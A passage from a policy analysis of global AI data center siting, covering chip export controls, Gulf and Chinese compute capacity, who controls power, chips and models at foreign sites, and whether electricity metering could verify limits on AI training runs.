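| Total H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |

Most of the gap is in power, but Huawei would need more chips to use more power. A single 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.46 million 910Cs. Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. The electricity would be much easier to find, since running 1.46 million of these chips at full power all year would take about 20 TWh, or roughly 0.2% of China's electricity consumption.

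Other evidence suggests that chips are the constraint. Only about 76% of the rack space in the Horinger district is in use. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the empty racks.

Cheap power does not make up for weaker chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American data centers are much more cost-efficient even though Chinese electricity is cheaper. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a gigawatt of equipment costs about the same at Horinger as at Colossus 2. If that is right, and the equipment lasts five years, each H100 equivalent costs about $15,800 a year at Horinger with free electricity, compared with $6,800 at Colossus 2 with electricity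 at $50 per megawatt-hour.

US export controls cause much of China's shortage of AI chips. They keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and restrict the manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs to make its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei. Memory is the tightest limit in 2026, when Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's advantage in memory should shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia will also get more computing capacity from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

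China's energy would become far more valuable if Washington relaxed its chip export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 4.2 GW, assuming an illustrative 1.4 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them. China added more than 8 GW of generating capacity a week in 2024. At that pace, it could build enough for the chips in about two weeks, even allowing for the low average output of wind and solar. The United States would struggle to find that much new power so quickly, so the controls matter more to China's AI capacity than any plausible change in its power supply.

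### The Gulf: power and money, but not yet much compute

Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which is what most developers want. For this reason, Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first, with returns 3.5% above those in the United States before accounting for the war. The hot climate barely matters, since extra cooling costs about 0.6% of a data center's value.

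The Gulf has announced far more data center capacity than it has built. In 2025 Abu Dhabi and Washington announced a 5 GW campus. OpenAI's Stargate UAE project is to take up 1 GW of it, with the first 200 MW planned to open in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, set a target of about 1.9 GW by 2030. Data centers across the Middle East used 1.7 TWh in 2025, which implies a total capacity of only about 0.4 GW. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would be more than twelve times as large, though its first 200 MW would be about a fifth the size of New Carlisle.

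Access to chips was the region's main limit before the war. It had land, gas, solar power and large state investment funds, but needed American permission to import the best chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. At about 1.8 kW each, 35,000 chips would draw about 63 MW, just over 1% of the planned power of the Abu Dhabi campus.

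The 2026 war made security a limit as well. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon Web Services data center, and Iran publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe disruption at the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which delayed building materials, and changes to in-person work at some data center developers. The price of war insurance rose nineteenfold by one estimate, to $5 million per $100 million of cover, and insurers reduced the amount they would cover.

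If an owner could insure a whole $37.8 billion site for a year at that rate, the premium would be $1.9 billion, more than four times the cost of its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much lower premiums in their two war scenarios:

| | Delay | Added construction cost, excluding computers | Yearly war insurance, share of capital cost | Value compared with the United States |
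|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The prolonged war would drop the UAE to sixth place, while an 18-month delay alone would drop it only to fourth. Insurance and construction costs therefore do more damage than an extra six months of waiting. If premiums stayed near their wartime peak, the UAE would fare worse than in either scenario. These estimates are rough because good data on the war's effects is scarce, and they do not cover Saudi Arabia.

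The war does not seem to have threatened AI construction worldwide. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long Hormuz crisis probably wouldn't derail it, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The disruption to investment could also affect American sites, because Gulf funds help pay for some of them. The IEA thinks the crisis could influence where companies build and which fuels they use.

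### Canada and Germany: chips available, few giant sites

Canada has a cool climate and gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* lists it with Australia and the Nordic countries as places whose abundant energy attracts data centers. Canada can also import American chips far more easily than the Gulf states or China. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, Canada and Finland rank just behind the United States. But Canada has none of the three largest operating AI sites or the five largest under construction.

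Canada's natural advantages are worth less than they seem. If Canadian power cost half as much as American power, a 100 MW site would gain about $221 million over its life, but a four-month delay in opening would cancel that gain. Cool air would be worth up to another $60 million.

Cheap hydropower is also limited, and provinces have other uses for it. Quebec has required government approval for new connections of 5 MW or more since 2023. British Columbia decided in 2025 to offer AI projects 300 MW in its first two-year allocation, less than a third of what New Carlisle already has. Both provinces have a great deal of power, but their governments limit how much goes to data centers because they also have to consider factories, electric heating and exports to the United States. American companies also have less reason to cross the border while they can still get power at home.

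In Germany, energy is a serious obstacle. Developers can buy the chips, but a grid connection can take up to seven years, and some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium because of the backlog. Germany came last in the model. Faster connections would help it more than electricity subsidies, unless the subsidies were very large.

Better grids alone would not bring frontier compute to Europe. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for very large AI data centers. By December, OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 100,000 advanced chips, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals. Public funding and procedure held up the plan before any developer had to wait for a grid connection.

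### Why scarce chips make early power more valuable

A shortage of either chips or energy can make the other more valuable, though the two are often presented as rival explanations for where compute is built. Chips are much easier to ship than power plants, so a company that has secured a limited number of chips will send them wherever it can switch them on first, among the places where it is allowed and willing to operate. Export rules, security and capital determine which countries qualify, and how soon each can supply power strongly influences the choice among them.

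This balance could change later in the decade. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. If new factories then make chips plentiful, more chips will have to wait for electricity, and countries with spare power will be better placed to attract data centres. The price of power would also matter more if chips became cheaper. If the capital cost in the first calculation were halved, doubling the electricity price would add about 10% to the yearly cost instead of 5.5%.

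Customers would still matter more than either price. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 5% rise in revenue increases a data center's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's total prewar advantage over the United States. A country that can supply cheap power quickly therefore can't expect many data centers if the companies that own the chips doubt they can sell the computing.

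## Does supplying the power give control over the compute?

A government or company that supplies a data center's electricity can shut it down, but supplying power does not let it use the chips or choose the models. The UAE and Saudi Arabia control the land and the power for their data centers, while the US government and American companies have controlled the supply of chips and much of their use. In July 2026 the US government gave up part of its control over chips in the UAE, for reasons that had little to do with energy.

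### Who can do what, and how fast

| Part of control | Who usually holds it | What the holder can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | National, state and local governments | Refuse or delay a site, inspect it, or seize it | Refusal takes months; seizure by force takes hours |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators and fuel suppliers | Cut or ration supply, or raise its price | Seconds for a grid cut, though backup power can cover hours or days |
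| Building | Developer or landlord | Keep people out or refuse to renew a lease | Days to years, depending on the contract and the courts |
| Chips and export licenses | Chipmakers and the government that licenses their exports | Refuse new chips, attach conditions, demand reports | New shipments stop at once; installed chips keep working |
| Daily operation | Cloud company | Choose customers, check what they do, suspend accounts | Minutes |
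| Models | AI developer | Withdraw access or change the terms of use | Minutes, unless somebody has already copied the model |

A host can cut the power quickly, but this stops every customer's work at the site, and the operator can move much of that work elsewhere. Each idle gigawatt also wastes about $630 million of capital a month, assuming the site cost as much per gigawatt as SpaceX's Colossus 2. A host that has invested in the site shares that loss, so its threat to cut the power is less credible.

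An export ban works much more slowly. At an illustrative failure rate of 6% a year, about 73% of a site's chips would still be running after five years without replacements. A host that seized the site could run freely downloadable models on those chips, but it would lose the operator's support and any further American shipments.

### What Washington kept in 2025

The Biden administration had planned to steer where AI computing went worldwide. Its last export rule sorted countries into three tiers, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were furious to be placed in the middle tier with some 150 others. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it negotiated with individual governments instead.

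Two days later it unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Under the terms in the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the campus and American companies operate the data centers. Only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers may use the computing capacity, and the two governments work together to check customers' identities. The first large project is Stargate UAE, which G42 (2025) is building for OpenAI.

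The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House (2025). At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, matching a full 5 GW campus in the UAE would take about $190 billion.

The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL, cited sources who said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The November 2025 approval for G42 covered up to 35,000, or 7% of that annual figure. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which US officials would monitor. The statement did not list the requirements, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization that supports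 the exports, asked the government to publish them.

The UAE says the safeguards include regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments, under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025)). In February 2026 G42 proposed going further, with a system that would continuously show where American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026)).

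After a meeting in March, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology but would continue to make their own sovereign decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). Until then, the UAE could decide whether to host the computers, but it depended on Washington to approve each shipment.

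### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the United States exempted a list of recipients in the UAE from chip licenses. The terms come from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
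| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | Must become US companies by then or apply for approval again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| Everyone else | Yes | Can apply to join the list, with a decision due in 30 days |

The exemption applies only if everyone who receives and uses the chips in the UAE is on the list. Anthropic is not on it.

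*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington gave away a valuable asset for very little in return. The security conditions and the limits on remote use by Chinese customers were part of the export licenses, so they do not cover chips that need no license. The US government also has less information about the sites and less legal authority over them. Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments from the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites matching investment in the United States, which the UAE had already promised in 2025.

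Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejects the criticism and says the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has reason to keep its monitoring in place, since it needs American approval again within nine months. But it could stop more easily than if its license required the monitoring.

The deadline is Washington's main remaining leverage over G42. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, The Next Web reports, citing Bloomberg. The company had already removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. American ownership would put G42's managers more firmly under US law, but Abu Dhabi would still control the land, the power and the police.

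This leverage will weaken as chips arrive. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the campus needs only about 110,000 chips to use its first 200 MW, and G42 could legally import all of them before April 2027 if Nvidia could supply them. The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date, so the UAE's armed forces could keep buying chips even if G42 lost its status.

### Saudi Arabia as a landlord

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but still needs licenses. No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia signed an AI agreement with Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covers it in one sentence, which promises access to American systems and protection of US technology "from foreign influence". Humain, the state-owned AI company, received approval with the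 same 35,000-chip limit and security conditions as G42.

The projects announced that month included a 2 GW computing cluster with the American startup Luma AI and a 500 MW project with Nvidia, according to Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*. Contracts since then have been smaller, and foreign companies will use much of the capacity. In October 2026 Humain added 84 MW with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The first customer for its campus at Neom is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Under such contracts Humain earns rent and learns to run large sites, but its tenants choose which models to run.

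Humain's latest loans show that a power connection costs far less per megawatt than the chips that use it. A state infrastructure fund agreed in November to lend the company up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Up to $373 million of this is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, and up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

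The $373 million is about 1% of the cost of a 1 GW site like Colossus 2, and the kingdom needs American permission for the chips, which are the most expensive part of the rest. Nexithon Technologies concludes that whoever controls the connection will set the terms for everyone else, which would be true if chips were plentiful and connections were scarce everywhere.

### A site in Texas and a site near Paris

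These parts of control are divided differently in the United States, and differently again in a country that wants its own computing capacity, such as France. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in a data center near Paris whose main user is Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

| | Stargate UAE | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Campus near Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Abu Dhabi's government | City, county and state | French local and national authorities |
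| Electricity | State-owned suppliers | Texas grid, plus gas turbines at the site | France's mostly nuclear grid |
| Building | G42 | Private developer | Investors including MGX |
| Chips | US exemption for listed recipients | No export license needed | US license requirement exists but is not enforced |
| Main AI company | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mistral |

Several authorities have some control over the power supply to the Abilene site in Texas, but that doesn't let any of them take over the site or decide what its computers do. Local officials can refuse permits, and state regulators decide what large customers pay. The grid operator can order power cuts in an emergency, and a 2025 state law requires new sites of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the operator disconnect them. Federal officials can order power plants to keep running, though the ruling on Michigan's Campbell coal plant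 narrowed that authority.

Seizure is also much harder under American law. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to. An owner in Texas can expect a court to hear a similar case quickly. An American company in Abu Dhabi would depend more on diplomacy and on Abu Dhabi's wish to attract other investors.

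France has plenty of electricity, and it also has much that the Gulf states lack, including a leading AI developer and independent courts. Supporters of sovereign computing, meaning capacity that a country's own laws and institutions control, want to avoid dependence on American cloud companies. One reason is that a 2018 US law lets American courts order those companies to hand over data they store abroad.

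But the chips come from Nvidia. US rules require a license for the most advanced AI chips worldwide, but the Commerce Department enforces this requirement only for certain groups of countries, according to the Federal Register notice on the UAE. France is outside those groups, so its access depends on that enforcement policy. A sovereign site can protect data and keep running during a trade dispute, but France could not expand it for long without American approval.

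### Has energy brought lasting influence?

The argument that energy-rich states will gain influence starts from the shortage of sites with power. If American companies can't get enough electricity at home, they will have to build where a foreign government can provide it, and that government can ask for something in return. The UAE's rise from restricted buyer to favored partner in 14 months appears to support this.

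Washington's stated reasons for the July rule do not include the UAE's electricity supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule itself adds trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leber and colleagues think energy may have counted, along with capital, diplomacy and military strength. They are probably right, but an ally with only cheap power would have had much less to bargain with.

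Investing also gives the Gulf a more direct say in AI companies than supplying power does. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds are discussing a share in a financing round for OpenAI of $20 billion to $30 billion. A large shareholder can press for changes anywhere the company works, while a host can affect only the sites on its territory. Through MGX, Abu Dhabi has a stake in a data center near Paris to which it supplies no electricity.

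American critics allege that some of the money bought policy directly. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* says that Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report comes from Trump's political opponents, and the timing does not prove that the investment caused the policy actions. If the allegation is true, it is further evidence that the influence came through finance.

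The opposing view is that chip suppliers and cloud operators keep control. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that the United States could demand concessions because only it could provide high-end chips in large numbers. Events up to mid-2026 fit this view well. To obtain chips, G42 gave up Huawei equipment, accepted monitoring and began considering American owners. Saudi Arabia has larger oil reserves than the UAE but is still waiting for the same status.

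The July rule exposed the weakness in this position, because a supplier has influence only while it is willing to refuse to supply. A later administration could bring back the license requirement but could not recall chips already installed. American influence over those chips would depend on the companies that run the sites and the developers that own the models.

The host country would have more influence if the sites were larger. OpenAI could lose 200 MW in Abu Dhabi with little lasting damage. The full 5 GW would be several times as large as any AI site operating in November 2026, and losing it would seriously harm any developer. Companies can limit the risk by keeping enough capacity elsewhere to absorb the loss of their sites in any one country.

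### Theft, attack and the Chinese alternative

Security critics worry more that a host government could copy a model's weights than that it could switch the computers off. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. At one byte each, a trillion weights fit on a one-terabyte drive. An operator can encrypt the weights and limit how fast data leaves the building, but a government with physical access has more time and more ways to attack those defenses than an outside hacker. Leber and colleagues expect the loss of American oversight to make weights harder to protect in the UAE.

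How much is at risk depends on how the site is used. A developer that serves only older or smaller models from Abu Dhabi exposes less than one that trains its newest model there. The 2025 announcement describes the campus as a regional base for cloud services, but Stargate UAE will be large enough for either serving or training. Neither the announcement nor the July rule excludes the most capable models.

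Critics of the deals also warned about war, writing in remarks quoted by The National (2025) that moving data centers to "another conflict-prone region would be a major unforced error". The Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data center less than a year later supported their warning. Power plants are even harder to protect than server halls, so a host that supplies the electricity gives an enemy another way to shut down the site.

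Supporters answer that a refusal would push Gulf governments toward Chinese suppliers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region" (The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025)). The American Security Project, a research organization in Washington, argues that earlier export controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East. Beijing promotes AI for policing, city management and industry, and could use those systems for surveillance.

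This argument is stronger for city cameras than for frontier compute. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips even for China, so it could not have supplied a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in 2026. It may be able to later in the decade, which gives Washington a reason to build lasting ties now. But Washington could have built those ties without dropping its conditions, since the UAE had accepted them in 2025 and was still asking for more chips.

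### Power plants at the site

A data center with its own gas plant does not depend on the grid, but it needs a constant supply of fuel. A 1 GW plant that turns half of the gas's energy into electricity burns about 4.8 million cubic meters a day. Few sites can store that much, so the plant would shut down soon after the pipeline stopped delivering gas. Replacing the gas with diesel would take roughly 6 million liters a day, or about 200 tanker trucks.

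The operator also depends on the companies that maintain its turbines and on the officials who enforce air pollution rules. Colossus 2 has to deal with officials in two states because its turbines are across the state line. Trouble on the grid can also affect a gas plant. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, frozen wells and power cuts at gas facilities reduced the fuel supply just as power plants needed it most.

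Generating power on site from gas would not make a foreign operator in Abu Dhabi more independent of the government. The gas would come from ADNOC, the state oil company, so the operator would switch from one state-owned supplier to another. In the United States, an operator can buy from many gas producers, although the last stretch of pipeline often has a single owner.

Solar panels and batteries need no fuel but take up far more land. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock. An operator that owned such a plant could run for years without a fuel supplier, although the host country could still take the land. Reactors seldom need refueling, but only a few companies make their fuel, and governments control its export.

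### Can power use reveal a large training run?

Some AI governance researchers want to use electricity to check whether a country or company is keeping to an agreed limit on training. Computers can't run without power, and utilities already measure it. The worked example here uses approximate chip speeds and power ratings to show what a meter could detect. It assumes a limit of 10^26 operations, which the United States used as a reporting threshold from 2023 until 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that set it.

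1. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the training run takes about 69 million chip-hours.
2. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours before cooling.
3. Spread over 90 days, that is an average of 45 MW.
4. Blackwell chips, with about 2.5 times the speed at 1.8 kilowatts each, need only about 50 gigawatt-hours, or 23 MW.

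A 45 MW load is easy to find in a small town but not on a large campus. In 90 days, a 1 GW site full of Blackwell chips could do one training run about 40 times as large as the limit, or 40 separate runs just within it, using the same total electricity. The total therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of a run, and inspectors need to know which chips are inside to calculate it. The bound also goes out of date as chips become more efficient.

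Second-to-second changes in power demand reveal more about what the computers are doing. A large training run produces sharp, regular swings, while demand from users' requests tends to follow the time of day. In 2022 a team at MIT published monitoring logs from its own computing cluster to test how well software could identify different AI jobs. An inspector at the substation would lack the team's detailed readings from inside the cluster and, unlike the team, could face an operator trying to disguise its jobs.

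Operators also have legitimate reasons to hide the pattern. Utilities want them to smooth out sudden swings in power use, which they can do with batteries or software. Some newer training methods spend much of their time generating trial answers, which looks like ordinary use of a model. A developer could split one training run among several sites, or keep chips busy with useless work to disguise a pause. Detailed power readings might also reveal trade secrets, which would make companies reluctant to share them.

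Electricity use is better evidence that a large site exists than of how much computing it does. In Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger data center, the highest estimate of computing power was about four times the lowest. That range would be far too wide to prove that somebody had broken a limit, but inspectors could use such estimates to decide where to look. A site with its own gas plant would not appear on a utility's meter, though its turbines, pipeline and waste heat would be hard to hide.

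Stronger proposals rely on the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the run. Power data could then help catch anyone using undeclared chips. A host country's utility would be well placed to collect that data, but rival governments would have to trust its meters or install their own.
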